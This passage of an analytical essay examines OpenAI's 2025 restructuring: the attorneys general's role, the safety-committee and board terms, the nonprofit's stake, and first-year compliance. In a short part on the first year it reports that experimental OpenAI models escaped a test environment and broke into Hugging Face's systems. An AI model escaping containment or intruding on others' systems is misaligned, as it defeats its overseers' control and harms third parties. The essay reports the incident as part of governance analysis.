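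The attorneys general were involved before the letter. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, more than six months earlier, and later hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Her office attributes OpenAI's change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Bonta said in October 2025 that his investigation had lasted a year and a half (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). That figure must be approximate, because news of the plan came out around the autumn of 2024, but it still puts the start well before the letter.

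OpenAI had another reason to strengthen the nonprofit. In February 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Altman and the board were considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's directors while they fended off Musk's takeover bid. They had not made a firm decision, according to Reuters' *OpenAI weighs special voting rights to guard against hostile takeovers, FT reports* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*, noted that such rights could also help OpenAI answer its critics. Hedley's suspicion that OpenAI had repackaged an old idea rests on this report. If Hedley was right, their own letter had little to do with the reversal. Alternatively, the AGs may have turned an idea OpenAI already had into a commitment.

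The timing is some evidence that Hedley's letter contributed to OpenAI's reversal. Chan Loui was surprised by how quickly OpenAI changed course, and thought the letter and the California petition had shown the attorneys general how many different groups were worried. But the petition, the former employees' brief and Hedley's letter arrived within nine days of each other, so the timing can't show how much each one mattered. Chan Loui also suggested that the board had begun asking harder questions, or that investors wanted certainty, but said it was hard to know from outside.

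Tech Policy Podcast's *OpenAI's Tumultuous Corporate Reboot* links to a report in *The Information* whose headline describes OpenAI executives as "rattled by campaigns" against the restructuring. Like the other evidence, the headline doesn't identify whose campaigns they were.

Whitmer gave a participant's view in November 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*. Whitmer doubted that anyone would ever know how much the outside pressure had mattered, but said it felt like "a big impact". The group had tried to help the AGs' staff, who could demand documents from OpenAI but had less background in AI. Whitmer thought public support had also encouraged them to stand up to a rich opponent. This is plausible, though Whitmer had an obvious interest in believing it. Whitmer also gave Jennings credit for having already filed a brief in Musk's case around the time of the December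 announcement.

Whitmer mentioned, as a small sign of the group's influence, that one of the October agreements used the word "primacy", which the group had used in its advocacy. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's website had already described the "primacy of the mission above all" in 2023, and the group quoted that passage in its May letter.

The group may have influenced what happened between May and October more than it influenced the reversal itself. OpenAI did not offer a mission-first duty for the PBC's directors in either its announcement or its letter to Bonta. By October, Jennings had obtained one for safety and security decisions, narrower than the one the group had asked for. Her office says she had focused on the primacy of OpenAI's safety mission since the start of her review, so she may well have asked for the duty anyway. But five months before OpenAI accepted it, the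 group had given both attorneys general a specific way to write that duty into the PBC's certificate.

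## The October 2025 agreements and how they have held up

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. Bonta's office had signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit the day before, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection on the 28th. Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal in return for twenty commitments, but neither endorsed it. Bonta made his agreement conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. Neither side can end the California agreement alone, and disputes about it go to the San Francisco Superior Court.

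### The terms

The most important term for Hedley's campaign governs how the PBC's directors make decisions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires them to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". OpenAI put this rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. In May, the group had asked for the certificate to include a general duty to put the mission first. On other matters, such as lobbying, directors still balance the mission against shareholders' returns.

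The nonprofit's board also keeps its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. The SSC can demand safety measures and halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI promised a contract giving the SSC an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety and security actions. The SSC's chair cannot be a PBC director but can attend all the PBC's board meetings. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the SSC since before the deal.

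A special class of shares, Class N, gives the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. Not for Private Gain found in the certificate that other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written consent to change its mission, sell the company or let other shares vote in director elections.

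Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a material cut in its own rights. The notice gives an attorney general three weeks to go to court, but not the power to veto the change. Bonta can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine it. Jennings obtained very similar terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

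### The risky release under the new rules

In the example of the model with unfinished bioweapon tests, the PBC's directors must now treat the release as a safety question. This means they can't count the revenue lost from a delay as a reason to release the model, though they can still consider what the public would lose.

If they approve the release anyway, the SSC can stop it. If the SSC does nothing, the nonprofit's full board can replace the PBC's directors. If that board does nothing either, an AG can sue its members for breaching their duty to the mission, or sue OpenAI for breaking the agreement. Shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the company can also sue on its behalf, and 80,000 Hours noted that their chances are better now that the mission is in the certificate.

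This is formally close to the result under the LLC, but the same few people make the decision at almost every stage. When the deal closed, every nonprofit director except Kolter, including the other three members of the SSC, also sat on the PBC's board. A director who had just approved the release as a member of the PBC's board would then have to consider halting it as a director of the nonprofit.

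Both roles carry the same duty on safety questions, so the overlap is less of a legal problem than it looks. It becomes a problem when directors have to decide whether something is a safety question. The California agreement does not define the term, and the SSC's detailed powers are in a September 2024 nonprofit board document that OpenAI has not published.

### What the campaign got

Of the group's main requests in April and May 2025, it got two in full, four in part and three not at all.

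| Request | Result | What the agreements provide |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the restructuring | Refused | The PBC replaces the LLC |
| Put the mission first in directors' duties | Granted in part | Only on safety and security |
| Keep the nonprofit's powers over the company | Granted in part | It appoints and can remove directors, and can halt releases, but no longer manages the company |
| Protect those powers from later changes | Granted | Changes need the nonprofit's consent |
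| Continuing supervision by the AGs | Granted | Regular meetings and 21 days' notice |
| A mostly independent board | Granted in part | Yes, but the PBC's board decides who is independent |
| Keep the stop-and-assist commitment | Granted in part | The PBC adopts the Charter, but not in its certificate |
| Keep the profit caps | Refused | No caps |
| Keep AGI for the nonprofit | Refused | No special right to AGI |

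The AGs' supervision is narrower than before because the nonprofit controls less of the business. But Not for Private Gain argued that the AGs could supervise OpenAI more closely in practice. They had always been able to examine the company, and now they also had scheduled meetings and specific promises to check.

The Charter is a limited gain because, in the California agreement, the PBC promises only to "publish" it as a description of the principles it will use. A lawyer in Jennings' office told the *Financial Times* that this was "one of the key concessions that we got". The group agreed that it was important, but pointed out that the stop-and-assist commitment would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate.

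The loss of AGI is more clear-cut. Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights did not cover AGI, so OpenAI could have chosen not to sell it. According to 80,000 Hours, Microsoft's rights now include AGI and run to 2032. Fortune (2025) reported that its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030 or when AGI is verified, whichever comes first. The group called losing AGI "a poignant loss", though it accepted that keeping AGI for the nonprofit would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing.

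### The money

Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, and it was raising money at a reported $340 billion when the press put the nonprofit's future stake at $30 billion. The stake was therefore between

$30 billion ÷ $340 billion ≈ 9 per cent and $30 billion ÷ $157 billion ≈ 19 per cent.

In October 2025 the nonprofit received 26 per cent of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the company. At that value, 9 per cent would have been worth $45 billion and 19 per cent $95 billion. So the larger stake of 26 per cent gave the nonprofit an extra $35 billion to $85 billion, and the rest of the increase came from OpenAI's growth.

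The nonprofit also received a warrant, which is a right to more shares later. It pays only if the PBC's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years, or about 17 per cent a year over the full period. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Obsolete cited a report in *The Information* that the nonprofit could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a value of $5 trillion. Hedley's group worried that the warrant would give the nonprofit, and so the SSC, a reason to prefer speed to caution.

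In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the caps. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate what that right was worth, because the caps are still secret. Even if they were public, its value would depend almost entirely on the chance that OpenAI becomes far more valuable than any company in history.

Obsolete used estimates by the economist Anton Korinek to describe a future in which AGI makes OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion, with the "overwhelming majority" going to the nonprofit under the caps. Suppose that means 90 per cent. The nonprofit would have had about $28 trillion, against $8 trillion from a 26 per cent stake, leaving aside the warrant. The expected loss is then

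chance of this future × $20 trillion.

The nonprofit gave up $20 billion if the chance is 0.1 per cent, and $1 trillion if it is 5 per cent. Someone who accepts the lower estimate might well think the nonprofit got a bargain.

### How people judged the deal

On the day OpenAI completed the restructuring, Obsolete reported that Hedley saw two "silver linings" in it. PBC directors could consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, and the SSC could require safety measures or halt a deployment. Hedley was less impressed by the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the PBC's directors, because the two boards were nearly identical. Todor Markov, one of the former employees who had backed Musk's case, called the outcome better than he had expected. He found the overlap somewhat less worrying because the AGs can enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to the mission.

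In November, Hedley signed a joint statement with Whitmer, Dong and Calvin. They called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but "a substantial improvement" on the first plan. Both descriptions fit, because the deal left the nonprofit with much less control than it had under the LLC but much more than OpenAI had proposed in December 2024.

OpenAI defended the deal mainly by citing money and speed. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the restructuring removed the biggest bottleneck in AI, access to computing power, according to OpenAI's account of a members' event. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, said that "great things can start happening much sooner" because the nonprofit now had money to spend. OpenAI promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which covers technical protection against AI's risks. Achiam's argument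 had some merit, since the nonprofit might have waited years for any profits above the caps. But OpenAI could have given the nonprofit more shares without taking away its management of the company.

Other critics rejected the deal outright. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it the greatest theft in human history, according to Obsolete. He thought the nonprofit should have received between 20 and 40 per cent of the PBC for control alone, before any compensation for lost profits. The nonprofit kept some control, so it was not owed that full share, but on his figures a 26 per cent stake leaves little compensation for the profits. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, wrote that OpenAI might be "one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history".

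Garrison Lovely, who writes *Obsolete*, saw modest gains in governance but objected to the AGs' reasoning. Legal experts had told Lovely that OpenAI should have to prove the restructuring would advance its mission. Bonta defended his decision on different grounds, saying his office had won concessions to ensure that charitable assets "are used for their intended purpose" and that OpenAI would prioritise safety, according to the California Department of Justice. Those concessions are a reason to prefer the final deal to the first plan, but not to prefer it to leaving the LLC in place.

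### The first year

In September 2026, the group published a review of whether OpenAI had kept its promises. Whitmer, Dong and Calvin signed it with two colleagues, but Hedley did not. Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI compliant with five of the twenty commitments it examined and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise.

The most encouraging evidence is Kolter's testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. He said the SSC had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Whitmer had worried that four part-time directors might give in to commercial pressure, and Kolter's testimony is some evidence that they didn't. But the public does not know which models the SSC delayed, for how long, or whether it made either request after the restructuring.

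The agreements faced a harder test in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not released these models, so the SSC's power to halt a release did not apply. The SSC also oversees development, and the group asked whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures or consulted it before testing resumed. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation.

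The group rated three commitments "potentially noncompliant":

- PBC directors must consider only the mission on safety and security. The group thought the Hugging Face incident and others called this into question.
- The PBC must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. The group found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC.
- Most PBC directors must be independent. Six of the nonprofit's ten directors, five of them besides Altman, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and all six sat on both boards.

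The first rating is the weakest, because directors can think only about the mission and still make a bad decision, and nothing in the review shows what they considered. The third would be hard to prove in court, because the agreement lets the PBC's board judge whether a director's outside interests matter. Critics have kept finding such interests. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment of the first year, lists a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the SSC member Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes.

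The complaint about staff is the strongest of the three, but the PBC may not be at fault. If the nonprofit and the PBC disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the California Attorney General's agreement lets the nonprofit's board decide, so the board could probably get staff for the SSC by insisting on them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit has the power to halt a release.

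The group also criticised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published procedure for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year but had not updated it for 17 months, so the document did not mention the SSC's power to stop a deployment. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework.

By late October 2026, OpenAI had to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. In July, two executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the boards of both the nonprofit and the for-profit company. On 9 September, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist, to the nonprofit's board alone. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepted that this met the requirement, but complained that nine of the eleven directors still sat on both boards.

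The California wording is slightly awkward for OpenAI because it calls for "at least one current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. That could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025 had to leave the PBC's board. Delaware's summary calls only for two nonprofit-only directors, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that. The appointment also fits the request Hedley and their co-signatories had made in November for a new nonprofit director with relevant expertise.

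The November statement had also called for a nonprofit chief executive independent of the PBC. The nonprofit had no chief executive when the group published its review, and the PBC had not yet produced its first annual report on the mission. The group wanted the report to explain what counts as a safety and security decision, when the SSC had used its powers, and how OpenAI would carry out the stop-and-assist commitment.

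The nonprofit had also been slow to spend its new wealth. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. By then its stake was worth roughly $190 billion or more, so the minimum was about 0.5 per cent of the stake. US law would require a private foundation to spend about 5 per cent.

### Subpoenas, a lawsuit and a stock market listing

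By June 2026, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). Bonta and Jennings took separate action after the Hugging Face incident. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. Jennings' department also served a subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

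On 16 November Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the PBC. He accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing dangerous models without proper monitoring. He asked the court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation and make OpenAI give up any resulting profits (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

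Bonta sued under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to ordinary companies as well as charities. He could have brought these claims even if OpenAI had cut the nonprofit off completely, so the case does little to test the restructuring agreements.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* raises doubts about one part of the agreements, OpenAI's promise to give Bonta's office regular meetings and "timely information about its operations". Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If he is right, he had not learned what he needed to know from the meetings.

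Six months after Kolter's testimony, Musk's lawsuit had not undone the restructuring, and Bonta was suing the nonprofit and PBC that the deal had created.

OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner, according to a CNBC report that Hedley's former co-authors cited.

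A listing would not by itself take away the nonprofit's Class N shares, but issuing new shares could make the directors it appoints easier to remove. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the nonprofit holds 26 per cent, removing a director against its wishes would take about 90 per cent of the other votes. Not For Private Gain calculated that a funding round in March 2026 may already have reduced the stake to 22.3 per cent, in which case about 86 per cent would be enough. The nonprofit would still choose the replacements. The group asked OpenAI to confirm that this power, and the SSC's contract with the PBC, would survive the listing.
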